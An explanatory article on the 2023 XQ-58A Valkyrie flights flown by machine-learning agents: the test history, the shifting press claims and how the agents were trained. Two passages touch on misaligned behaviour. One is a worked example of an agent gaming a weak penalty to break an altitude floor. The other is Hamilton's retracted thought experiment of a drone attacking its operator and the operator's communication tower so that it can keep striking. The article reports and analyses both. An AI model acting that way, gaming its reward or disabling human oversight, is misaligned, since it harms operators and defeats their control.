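# Machine-learning-trained flight control agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, 2023

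## The aircraft, the test teams and the two flights of 2023

The XQ-58A Valkyrie is a small uncrewed jet that Kratos, an American defence company, developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the research arm of the US Air Force. Neural networks flew it on 25 July and 22 August 2023 over the ranges of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. AFRL had trained them by trial and error in simulation, so no engineer wrote their rules for turning, climbing or pursuing a target. The July flight consisted of routine flying and navigation, plus one tactical exercise that the Air Force has never described. In August the networks flew against opponents that existed only in software.

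Public information about these flights comes from two press releases, a few news reports and interviews, and the slides of a safety study by the lead test engineer and a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These sources establish the dates, the aircraft and the general kind of task, but not how well the networks flew. The claim that the July flight was a first also differs between copies of the press release.

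### The Valkyrie

The Air Force classes the Valkyrie as "attritable". The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *XQ-58A Valkyrie* explains that such an aircraft is meant for repeated use but is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in combat. The Valkyrie first flew on 5 March 2019, two and a half years after the contract award.

The XQ-58A needs no runway. Rockets launch it from its transport trailer, and it lands under parachutes with airbags to soften the impact, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie*. Kratos' current data sheet, *Valkyrie* (2026), lists a length of 29 feet, a wingspan of 27 feet, a maximum rocket-launch weight of 6,000 pounds and a top speed of Mach 0.86. The baseline design has no landing gear, according to The War Zone's *Marine XQ-58 Valkyries With Landing Gear Will Launch Via Rockets Or Runways*, but Kratos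 now also sells a version that uses ordinary runways. The US Marine Corps has adopted the aircraft as a formal procurement programme.

An operator controls the Valkyrie from a ground station or from a fighter in the air, but does not have to work the controls by hand. King's *Autonomous aircraft testing arrives*, published when the first aircraft reached Eglin, explains that an onboard computer finds the flight path and throttle setting needed to carry out a command. The Valkyrie could therefore already fly itself, as an airliner does on autopilot, before the 2023 experiment used a neural network to issue the commands.

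### Load factor and the envelope

Two ideas from ordinary aeronautics come up throughout the story of these tests. Load factor, written Nz, is lift divided by weight:

Nz = L / W

In straight and level flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and the load factor is 1, the same 1 g a person feels sitting in a chair. In a level turn the aircraft banks and part of the lift pulls it into the turn, so the wings must produce more lift in total to keep it from sinking. The load factor is then 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank produces 2 g and a bank of about 80 degrees produces 6 g. Kratos gives the Valkyrie's range as -2 g to 6 g. A negative load factor means the lift points towards the belly, as when a pilot pushes the nose over sharply. At 6 g and maximum launch weight the wings carry 36,000 pounds.

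The envelope is the range of speed, altitude, attitude (the way the aircraft is pointing and banking) and load factor within which it may fly. The data sheet lists limits of up to Mach 0.86, 50 to 45,000 feet, and -2 g to 6 g, but in flight these limits depend on one another. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft can reach 6 g only at or above about two and a half times its stall speed in level flight. If a pilot or a computer commands 6 g at a lower speed, the wing stalls. A command that was harmless a minute earlier can therefore stall the wing once the aircraft has slowed. A test team may also set tighter limits than the maker's.

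### What the agent was

The programme used "agent" to mean the trained neural network that reads the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and issues flight commands. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024), the slides of the safety study, describes the agent's inputs and outputs most clearly. Ryan Bowers was the lead test engineer, and John Thomas is at MIT. The agent received the state of the aircraft, the safety limits in force and information about "external entities", meaning other things in the airspace. It put out a load factor, a roll rate (how fast the aircraft should rotate about its long axis) and a throttle setting.

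Roll rate, load factor and throttle are enough to steer a jet. To turn hard, a pilot rolls until the lift points in the desired direction and then pulls back on the stick. Roll rate governs the roll, load factor governs the pull, and throttle controls speed. The agent sent these three commands to the Valkyrie's conventional host flight computer, which moved the control surfaces to produce the commanded roll rate and load factor. The agent therefore worked at a lower level than a system that picks waypoints on a map, but at a higher level than one that deflects a tail fin.

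A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, usually called weights. It takes a list of measurements, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces an output, which here is the three commands. If the network rolls left when the opponent is to the left, it does so because of the values of its weights, not because it contains a written instruction to do so.

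Reinforcement learning is one way to find those values. The network issues commands in a simulated flight, and a scoring rule adds points for what the designers want and subtracts points for what they don't. This score is called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make commands that led to a higher score more likely, and runs the flight again. "Deep" reinforcement learning does this with a network of many layers. Major Ross Elder, a test pilot on the project, told a reporter that the drone "wants to kill and survive", which probably means that the scoring rule added points for shooting down an opponent and subtracted them for losing the aircraft. The agents had trained for millions of hours in such simulations before July 2023.

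### The people who built and tested it

The agents came from AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) team, whose programme manager was Terry Wilson. The team aimed to build an AI-driven autopilot that could handle basic flying and navigation, then go on to surveillance and combat beyond visual range, where opponents use sensors and missiles to fight from too far away to see each other. The U.S. Air Force release *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes this aim in its report on flights in December 2022, when AACO's agents flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, with safety pilots aboard.

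The 40th Flight Test Squadron at Eglin ran the Valkyrie flights. The War Zone's *XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone Has Joined Eglin Air Force Base's Test Wing* explains that the squadron belongs to the 96th Test Wing and does developmental testing of tactical aircraft. In late 2022 it took over the first of two government-owned Valkyries. Military ownership of the type was so new that, according to King, the squadron had to create much of the supporting infrastructure and logistics from scratch. Eglin's range was attractive because engineers in a central control room could follow the aircraft's performance in flight, and the base already had airspace and safety procedures for uncrewed aircraft.

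*A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat* (Lipton, 2023), a New York Times report from the base, names several of the people involved. Elder flew an F-15 beside the drone, and Captain Abraham Eaton, a flight test engineer, was responsible for judging its performance. "How do you grade an artificial intelligence agent?" Eaton asked Lipton. Two other officers had studied machine learning, one of them finishing a doctorate at MIT. On test days, a test conductor, a remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software and a chase pilot in the accompanying aircraft worked together, communicating by voice.

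Bowers and Thomas point out that the aircraft and the agents were developed in completely separate programmes before the team combined them. The Valkyrie's computer was not designed with a neural network in mind.

Both programmes drew on several years of earlier work. Skyborg, which the Air Force named in 2019 as one of its three "Vanguard" programmes for getting new technology into service quickly, produced the autonomy core system, flight software intended for many kinds of drone. A companion effort, Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experimentation (later Autonomous Aircraft Experimentation), supplied the aircraft and flight tests. The software first flew on 29 April 2021, for 130 minutes, on a Kratos UTAP-22 Mako, a drone descended from an aerial target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Skyborg Makes First Flight Aboard Kratos Mako*. It had made three flights on the Mako by 5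 May, according to Scott's *Skyborg ACS starts AAAx flight testing*. On 24 June the same software release flew for two and a half hours on a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, a much larger jet. The tasks were simple. Once a safety pilot had the Avenger steady and level, the software took over, followed navigation commands, and stayed within electronic boundaries and the flight envelope, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event*.

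### 25 July 2023

The first Valkyrie sortie with AACO's agents lasted three hours and took place in the Eglin Test and Training Complex, a group of ranges over the Gulf of Mexico. The fullest description of its tasks is a single sentence published two months later. King (2023) wrote in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that the July flight had demonstrated standard aviation tasks, navigation tasks and "safety guardrails", the layers of protection around the agent. This is consistent with Lipton's article of late August, in which he reported that Elder had flown within 1,000 feet of the drone "last month" and watched it reach assigned speeds and altitudes. Elder could not communicate with the Valkyrie directly, so he had to rely on what he saw.

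Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, also said in the press release that an agent had solved a "tactically relevant 'challenge problem'" in the air. A challenge problem is a set task that stands in for a harder class of tasks; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used dogfighting as the challenge problem in a sister programme. The task the Valkyrie's agent had to solve is unknown. DefenseScoop's *Air Force flight tests AI agents with Valkyrie drone* and The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat 'Challenge Problem' While Under AI Control* both reported that the Air Force gave no further details of the scenario. The War Zone's headline called it an air combat problem, but Hamilton said only that it was tactically relevant, which could equally describe an interception or finding a good position for a sensor.

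The best-known picture associated with the July flight may have been taken in April. It shows an F-15E of the 40th Flight Test Squadron in formation with a Valkyrie, and AFRL issued it with the July release under a caption in which AACO's agents are flying the drone. But the military's image archive dates the photograph, Wiles (2023), *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, to 7 April 2023. The file number on another official copy, the U.S. Air Force's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, begins with 230407, the same date. If that date is right, the picture does not show the July sortie, and if the caption were also right, agents would have flown the aircraft more than three months before their announced first flight. Nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy. Lipton's interview with the man who was in the F-15E is better evidence that one flew alongside in July.

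Lipton also describes an undated incident in "early tests", when the Valkyrie began a series of rolls and Elder at first thought that something was wrong. The team later worked out that rolling gave the software a clearer picture from its infrared sensors, and concluded that the manoeuvre had served the mission. It is a good example of what training by score can produce, since a human pilot would hardly choose to fly that way. But Lipton does not say whether it happened on either of the two announced flights, or whether the sensors were real or simulated, so it cannot count as a result of the July or August flight. *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 2024) reports a milder version of the same point from Hamilton, who told an audience in January 2024 that the team had to give the aircraft "some space" while it manoeuvred, because it might do things differently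 from a human.

### 22 August 2023

Four weeks after the first sortie, the same squadron launched a Valkyrie again, with support from AFRL and Kratos. This time the Air Force mentioned air combat. According to King, the neural networks flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated mission systems and simulated weapons. Mission systems include sensors such as radar and the equipment that interprets their data.

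So the airframe, the engine, the air and the host flight computer were real, but the fight was simulated. The published description of the agent says it took in "external entities" as data, so a computer could feed it the position and movement of a simulated aircraft, and the Valkyrie would physically roll and pull g in response. That is an inference from the slides; the Air Force has not described the set-up. If it is correct, the flight tested whether manoeuvres learned in simulation held up on a physical aircraft, but not whether the agent could find an opponent through a noisy radar, cope with one that did something no programmer had anticipated, or deliver a weapon.

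Captain Tyler Brown, the lead test aircrew, spoke afterwards of the chance to "fly alongside" the drone, which suggests that a crewed aircraft again accompanied it. Bowers said the team had "a lot of lessons learned" for future programmes but named none of them. DefenseScoop's *Latest Valkyrie drone flight test focused on AI-enabled air combat* reports that the Air Force did not immediately answer a question about which weapons and opponents the team had simulated. The article also describes the event as helping to "train" the algorithm, which is looser than the official story. King wrote that the flight helped to develop an already trained algorithm, and according to the slides the training took place in simulation. No source describes an agent learning while it flew the Valkyrie.

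In an article published on 27 August, five days after this sortie, Lipton described a test due "later this year" in which the drone would chase and kill a simulated enemy over the Gulf, working out its own strategy. That sounds very much like the flight of 22 August, which the Air Force did not announce until September. Lipton may have been describing that flight or a later one.

### How the July announcement changed

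AFRL's release about the July sortie exists in several versions, which differ on key points. In the broadest version, the flight was the first in which artificial intelligence agents controlled "an uncrewed jet aircraft". This wording appears in an official index entry, the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), and in a reprint, Defense Mirror's *AFRL Demonstrates AI piloted XQ 58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft*. Trade publications such as European Security & Defence repeated the claim. Eglin's own copy, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin*, limits it to the XQ-58A. A reprint of 3 August, ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (2023), narrows it further, to algorithms that AFRL had developed and trained by machine learning.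 The copy on the Air Force's main website, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, keeps that narrow claim but differs in two other ways.

| Version | What was new | Partnership behind the flight | Where the skills would transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Mirror reprint | AI agents controlling an uncrewed jet | Two years | "the CCA program" |
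| Air Force Research Laboratory, Eglin copy | AI agents controlling an XQ-58A | Two years | "the CCA program" |
| ASDNews reprint | AFRL's machine-learning-trained algorithms on an XQ-58A | Two years | "the CCA program" |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, main website copy | AFRL's machine-learning-trained algorithms on an XQ-58A | Four years | "other autonomy programs" |

CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft, the Air Force's plan to buy at least 1,000 drones as wingmen for its crewed fighters. Lipton put the planned spending at $5.8 billion over five years. One version of Hamilton's quotation calls skills "immediately transferrable" to the CCA programme, which ties a research flight to one of the service's largest planned purchases. The other version says "other autonomy programs", which names no particular programme. Both versions print the wording inside his quotation marks. Both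 were forecasts, and neither flight moved an agent from the Valkyrie to another aircraft.

The index entry with the broad claim and an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) article of the same title (2023) with the narrow claim are both dated 2 August 2023, as is a full copy with the later wording that AFRL posted to the military's media archive in March 2024. The order of the versions is therefore inferred from the early press coverage, which includes the broad claim and the CCA quotation, and from the ASDNews reprint, which has the new claim beside the old quotation. The rewriting was quick, since The War Zone was already reporting the four years of partnership in August. AFRL has given no public reason for the changes.

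### Was it a first?

The broad claim is false however one defines "artificial intelligence agents". If the term covers any software that flies an aircraft on its own, then Skyborg's autonomy core system qualifies, and it had flown uncrewed jets, the Mako and the Avenger, more than two years earlier. The War Zone noted at the time that the Valkyrie flight was not the first use of an AI-driven "computer brain" on an Air Force drone.

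Even if Skyborg's software is excluded because the Air Force did not present it as a product of machine learning, other learned agents had flown before the Valkyrie sortie. On 12 September 2022, ten months before that sortie, General Atomics ran an agent from its own reinforcement learning system on an MQ-20A Avenger for close to half an hour. Its press release *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) describes a "chase and avoid" task in which the flight path changed in real time to keep clear of adversaries, with target tracks from a network of infrared sensors. A second set of flights followed on 14 December, seven months before the Valkyrie sortie. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions Using Artificially Intelligent Pilots* (2023) lists three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. One steered the real aircraft around threats,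 another coordinated it with a virtual Avenger to chase a target, and the third chose between courses of action. These are a manufacturer's accounts of its own product and contain no more performance data than AFRL's release, but they are equally good evidence that the flights happened.

The test squadron separately claims in its slides that the first flight test of a "group-5" uncrewed aircraft flown by machine learning agents took place in July 2023. Group 5 is the military's top size class, for aircraft that weigh more than 1,320 pounds and operate above 18,000 feet. The Avenger is also in Group 5, as AFRL's account of the 2021 Skyborg flight shows, so this claim conflicts with the same two dates.

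The claim may still hold in a narrower form, with the Valkyrie as the first large uncrewed jet on which a learned controller commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle from moment to moment, as AFRL's agent did. General Atomics described updates to a flight path, with a government-supplied autonomy engine running alongside the agent. The distinction is reasonable and matters for safety, because a bad load-factor command can damage the aircraft much sooner than a bad waypoint. But General Atomics has not published exactly what its agents output, and neither AFRL nor the test squadron defended the claim on this ground.

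On 25 July 2023, AFRL's own machine-learning-trained algorithms made their first announced flight on an XQ-58A, and only the April photograph remains unexplained. In *Machine Learning-Trained Autonomy Tested By XQ-58 For Skyborg*, Trimble made the narrower claim that a Valkyrie had flown for the first time with "a certain tactical problem" solved in flight by AFRL's trained algorithms. AACO's agents had already flown the X-62 in December 2022, so the new element was the uncrewed aircraft.

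### What the Air Force did not publish

Several facts that anyone judging the agents would want are missing from the record of both flights:

- **Engagement results.** King reported that the August agents flew against simulated opponents. He did not report how many there were, how often an agent got into a firing position, or how often it lost.
- **Time under agent control.** The July sortie lasted three hours, but that includes the launch and the descent by parachute. The test conductor started the test points one at a time, and a remote pilot could fly the aircraft too. Three hours is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure could be far smaller.
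- **Cut-offs.** Software on the aircraft could disable an agent, and so could people. How often either did so, and for what reason, is unknown. Without this count and the hours under agent control, nobody outside the programme can work out even a crude rate of failure per hour.
- **The length of the August flight.** The Air Force gave a date and a place.
- **Flight conditions.** The speeds, altitudes and load factors that the agents actually reached are missing, and so is the weather. An agent that made gentle turns at a comfortable height in calm air has shown much less than one that pulled hard near the edge of the envelope, and the published accounts fit either.

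## How the agents were trained in simulation

AACO has never published the algorithm, network or reward behind the Valkyrie's agents, but engineers in the same laboratory, AFRL, described the general method shortly before the flights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) plans a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed one, and explains how the network would be trained. *CoRL* (Merrick, Heiner and colleagues, 2023) presents the laboratory's open software library for setting up such training. By 2023 Benjamin Heiner was AACO's behaviour development lead. Neither paper connects its work to the Valkyrie, so they are evidence of how AFRL approached such problems, but it may not have trained the Valkyrie's agents the same way.

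### The training loop

The trial and error takes place in many short simulated flights, called episodes, each divided into equal time steps. At each step, the network receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the situation, and outputs an action, which for the Valkyrie's agents meant their three commands. The simulator calculates where the action puts the aircraft a moment later, and the scoring rule returns the reward for that step. The training program stores the result and updates the network's weights after each batch of steps.

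Before training starts, engineers using the library that Merrick and colleagues built specify what the agent observes, which events end an episode, whether each ending counts as a win, a draw or a loss, and what adds or subtracts points. The software sums the rewards into one number for the network but also logs each one, so engineers can see whether an agent is gaining points by closing on the target or merely by surviving. Starting positions can come from a random distribution that widens as training goes on.

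The loop searches for the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions, here the network with its current weights) that collects the most reward over time. Gorton, Strand and Brathen set out the standard formulation in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Written with the discount factor in place, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]

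Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all possible episodes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead an agent's training reaches. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in full Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2020 contest of simulated dogfights. The entry used γ = 0.99 and issued flight commands 50 times a second, so a reward 100 steps, or two seconds, away keeps 37 per cent of its value, and a reward one minute away keeps almost none. That may be enough for a gunfight, but AACO was aiming at combat beyond visual range, where a good position can take minutes to produce a benefit. One remedy is for the agent to decide less often. If it holds each command for five seconds, a minute is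 only 12 steps, and at the same γ a reward one minute away keeps 89 per cent of its value. AACO's time step and discount factor are unpublished.

### Actor and critic

Hobbs and colleagues assume proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. It trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it outputs a most likely value for each command and a spread around that value. During training, the program picks a value at random within the spread, so the agent tries actions it hasn't tried before. The critic estimates how much discounted reward is still to come from the same situation.

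The critic is used to separate good decisions from good luck. Suppose it expects 40 points from a certain position, the actor rolls hard left, and the rest of the episode yields 46. The difference, +6, is the advantage of that roll. If the critic had expected 60 points from a different position, the same 46 points would give an advantage of −14, and the update would make the actor's command there less likely.

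A single lucky episode could still push the weights a long way in a bad direction. PPO guards against this by comparing the new policy with the old one. Let ρ be the probability of the command under the new weights divided by its probability under the old, and A its advantage. The update then maximises

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. For a command with a positive advantage, the program gains nothing more once that command is 20 per cent likelier than before. For a bad one the gain stops once it is 20 per cent less likely. The program then flies new episodes with the adjusted actor and repeats the process. When training is over the critic has done its job, and the actor can fly alone.

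PPO is still a common choice. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, used it with an F-16 flight model in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) compared it with three other actor-critic methods on a two-against-two fight beyond visual range, training each one five times. PPO reached the highest reward, one of the others leveled off at a lower reward, another improved and then got worse, and the last barely improved. But Lockheed's team had done well in 2020 with soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for varying its actions. PPO is therefore only a reasonable guess for the algorithm used to train the Valkyrie's agents.

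### What AACO has disclosed

The simulator was AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, which the Air Force uses to build simulated battles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL, AFTC collaborate on future technology via weeklong autonomy summit* reports that Wilson, AACO's manager, described the choice at a meeting in November 2022. He said one of the major hurdles was connecting the training system to a simulation with several reliable aircraft types and sensors. The goal was for the agents to fight in formations and beyond visual range at least as well as weapons school graduates, the Air Force's best-trained fighter pilots. Wilson also said that some agents followed written rules and others were trained by reinforcement learning, but Bowers and Thomas list only deep reinforcement learning for the Valkyrie.

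AACO's slides list the safety limits among the agents' inputs, whereas Lockheed's designers wrote a fixed altitude floor into the reward. An agent that receives the limits as numbers can, in principle, obey a floor of 5,000 feet one day and 10,000 feet the next without retraining, provided that its trainers varied the limits from episode to episode. AACO has not said whether they did.

The level at which an agent issues its commands differs a good deal from one project to another.

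| Agent | Commands | Interval between commands | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Stick, rudder and throttle inputs | 1/50 second | Aiming, position, avoiding the floor |
| AACO, on the Valkyrie | Load factor, roll rate, throttle | Not published | Not published |
| Dantas and colleagues | Heading and airspeed | About 5 seconds | Team's angle and speed advantage |

The Brazilian agents had the easiest flying task because Dantas and colleagues held altitude constant and replaced only one branch of an existing rule-based program. Written rules still handled collision avoidance and the return flight. AACO's agent had to control its own altitude and load factor, so it could fail in more ways and its reward had to account for more.

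### The price of breaking a limit

According to Bowers and Thomas, the agents "were trained to stay within limits". In reinforcement learning, this is usually done by subtracting reward when the agent breaks a limit or comes close to one. An agent that maximises total reward will still break a limit whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts.

In an invented example, an agent flying an intercept earns 100 points for reaching a firing position and loses p points for every second it spends below an altitude floor. Each step lasts one second, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A high route that stays above the floor takes 60 seconds, so its reward is worth 100 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 54.7 points at the start. A low route takes 40 seconds but spends ten of them below the floor, beginning 25 seconds in, so it is worth 66.9 − 7.4p points.

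With p = 1 the low route scores 59.5 and the agent learns to break the floor. With p = 2 it scores 52.0, and the agent learns to stay above. The penalty has to exceed about 1.6 points a second, but that figure holds only for this particular intercept:

| What the high route offers | Value of high route | Value of low route before penalty | Penalty per second needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing position after 60 seconds | 54.7 | 66.9 | 1.6 |
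| Firing position after 80 seconds | 44.8 | 66.9 | 3.0 |
| Nothing, because the target escapes | 0 | 66.9 | 9.0 |

A penalty of 2, which looked safe in the first case, therefore fails in the other two. An engineer who tested only the first kind of intercept would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to stay above the floor. Raising p to 1,000 causes a different problem, because early in training an unskilled agent incurs the penalty long before it first earns the prize, and it may learn to fly high and do nothing. Ending the episode at the floor works well when the agent would lose a lot of future reward, but less well when it is about to lose the fight anyway.

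The published Lockheed reward has an example of such a margin. One network chose, ten times a second, which of three specialised networks should fly. The penalty for flying below about 1,200 feet was close to 4 points a step, and the simulator declared the aircraft lost at the 1,000-foot floor. Holding the opponent in the gunsight earned the choosing network 5 points a step over most of the gun's range. It therefore still gained about 1 point a step for a low pass with a good shot, as long as the aircraft stayed above 1,000 feet. For each of the three specialised networks, a shot was worth less than 4 points, so the penalty outweighed it. Pope and colleagues mention an opponent that forced many floor strikes in training, but they don't trace them to this balance.

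A limit doesn't influence an agent if training includes no penalty for breaking it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's later dogfighting agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rules against overstressing the airframe. The team had to add such rules before live flight. Hobbs and colleagues treated the limits they planned to train into their network as "soft" constraints, meaning desirable but not required, and assigned collision avoidance and the boundary of the test area to separate software.

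### Hamilton's drone story

Two months before the first Valkyrie flight, a story about a badly designed reward made headlines around the world. Hamilton, the Air Force's AI test chief, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023, and the society published it in Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023). As quoted from that account in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to strike. Because it lost points when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

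The reported simulation in which an AI-powered drone attacked its operators did not take place. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that on 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military. Hamilton still stood by the point of the story, saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

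As in the intercept above, the reward in the story has no penalty for harming the operator and, after that is corrected, still has none for destroying the tower. But the simulation would have to be oddly designed, with an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy and a reward that counted strikes nobody had approved. The story fairly illustrates how a reward can go wrong, but it is not evidence about the Valkyrie's agents, whose published outputs don't include a weapon command.

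### Learning to fight in simulation

By 2023 there was good evidence that this kind of training could produce a skilled dogfighter, at least in a simulator. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gunfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran it. In the final event, an agent built by Heron Systems beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, mostly with quick, very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first met. In the last fight, the pilot survived those early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost.

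The Johns Hopkins engineers also had to build opponents for the contestants, and their best one learned by self-play. The newest version of the agent fought frozen copies of its predecessors, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, the program added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and training continued. This gave the agent opponents near its own level without anyone having to write them. The simulator gave a true score only at the end of a fight, which left the agent very little to learn from, so DeMay and colleagues considered two remedies. Reward shaping gives points during the fight for things an expert thinks are good, but they warned that it often encourages unintended behaviour. They preferred a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves closer to the real one each time it reaches a target win rate.

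Lockheed's team, which came second, instead shaped its rewards heavily with advice from fighter pilots. Its agent also faced thirty different opponents besides copies of itself. The Brazilian team shaped its reward too. For every pairing of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, the main term takes the angle by which the enemy's nose points away from the friendly, subtracts the angle by which the friendly's nose points away from the enemy, and divides by 180 degrees. It then averages the results across all pairings. A team pointing straight at opponents who are all facing directly away scores +1. The formula has no term for cooperation, but Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres. Earlier, informal trials with individual rewards had produced agents that pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

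Heron's agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, information no real sensor provides. The simulated opponents in the Brazilian study followed fixed rules, and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have learned little beyond how to beat those rules. It is not public whether AACO's simulated enemies learned, followed scripts, or did both.

### What "millions of hours" means

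The figure the Air Force quotes most often, millions of hours of simulation, comes from captions and press releases. *AFRL artificial intelligence agents*, a photograph caption from the Air Force Research Laboratory, states that the algorithms "matured during millions of hours" in AFSIM, along with ten sorties on the X-62 and ground tests with the Valkyrie.

A million hours is 114 years, but simulating that much flight can take far less time because a simulator can run faster than real time and a computing centre can run many copies at once. For example, a thousand copies, each running at 100 times real time, would produce 1,000 × 100 × 24 = 2.4 million hours of flight every day. These settings are illustrative, as AACO has mentioned high-performance computing but not how much of it. According to an AFRL video, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *AFRL’s Autonomous Aircraft Experimentation*, in 24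 hours the team may have trained an agent "many millions of times" on something that has happened once or twice in reality. The video puts the cost of an F-16 flight hour at tens of thousands of dollars, so a million real hours would cost over $10 billion.

The total therefore measures computing as much as experience, and such totals are easy to misreport. After the AlphaDogfight final, Aviation Week's *DARPA* credited Heron's agent with billions of dogfights and the equivalent of 30 years' flying. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item on the same contest, gave it 4 billion dogfights and roughly 12 years. Twelve years is about 380 million seconds, or about a tenth of a second per dogfight. The 4 billion was probably a count of single decisions, made at around ten a second, that someone later misreported as dogfights.

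Training hours are also a poor guide to an agent's skill. Pope and colleagues mention a training run of tens of thousands of engagements, none longer than five minutes, or less than about 8,300 hours in total. The Brazilian agents trained for 500,000 steps of roughly five seconds each. If that counts all 16 simulators together, as is usual, they had about 700 hours of simulated time, which the computer ran in under seven hours. AACO's figure is hundreds of times larger than either. It may reflect a harder task, a less efficient method, or many agents that the team trained and discarded. The Air Force has not said how much of the total went into the agents that flew.

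The total also doesn't measure how varied those hours were. A million hours is 12 million five-minute fights. If they all start head-on at 25,000 feet against the same scripted opponent, the agent has mostly practiced the same fight, and an opponent approaching from below may still be unfamiliar to it. The useful figures would be the range of starting positions, speeds, limits and enemy tactics, and how often the agent failed in each part of that range, but AACO has published none of them.

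More hours of training don't make a simulation more accurate. AFRL calls its simulations "high fidelity" without saying how closely the simulated Valkyrie matched the real one. Small differences can matter a great deal to a network that acts many times a second. Lockheed's team found that when the same network ran on a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over a fight, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. An error in the simulated aircraft is harder to deal with because training adapts the agent to it. If the simulated engine responds too quickly, for example, further training fits the agent more closely to that engine instead of the real one.

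## From the simulator to the XQ-58

Differences between a simulator and real flight, which engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap, can make a trained agent fly worse in the air or do something nobody saw in training. AACO's agents moved from simulation to flight in stages. A photo caption in the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) release on the July flight lists millions of hours in AFSIM, ten sorties on the X-62, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58 (ground tests in which the real flight computer runs while a simulation supplies the flight) and further ground tests. AFRL has published no results from any of these stages, but the causes of the gap are understood well enough to work out which errors each stage could have exposed.

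### Where the gap comes from

A simulator calculates lift, drag and turning forces from coefficients, numbers that engineers estimate from theory, wind tunnels or test flights. Accurate coefficients are hard to get even for a simple aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes how a team in the Netherlands trained a network to fly a 2.9-kilogram model aeroplane in pursuit of other drones. The team first made three flights to measure the aircraft's coefficients, including how fast lift increases as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. The first flight's figure for this was less than half that from either of the others, probably because the first flight relied on the autopilot's estimate of the angle, while the other two used a wind vane.

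Instruments also introduce errors. A simulator gives the agent the aircraft's exact speed and attitude unless engineers add noise. Real readings jitter and drift, and an agent trained only on exact values may respond to each jitter with a command.

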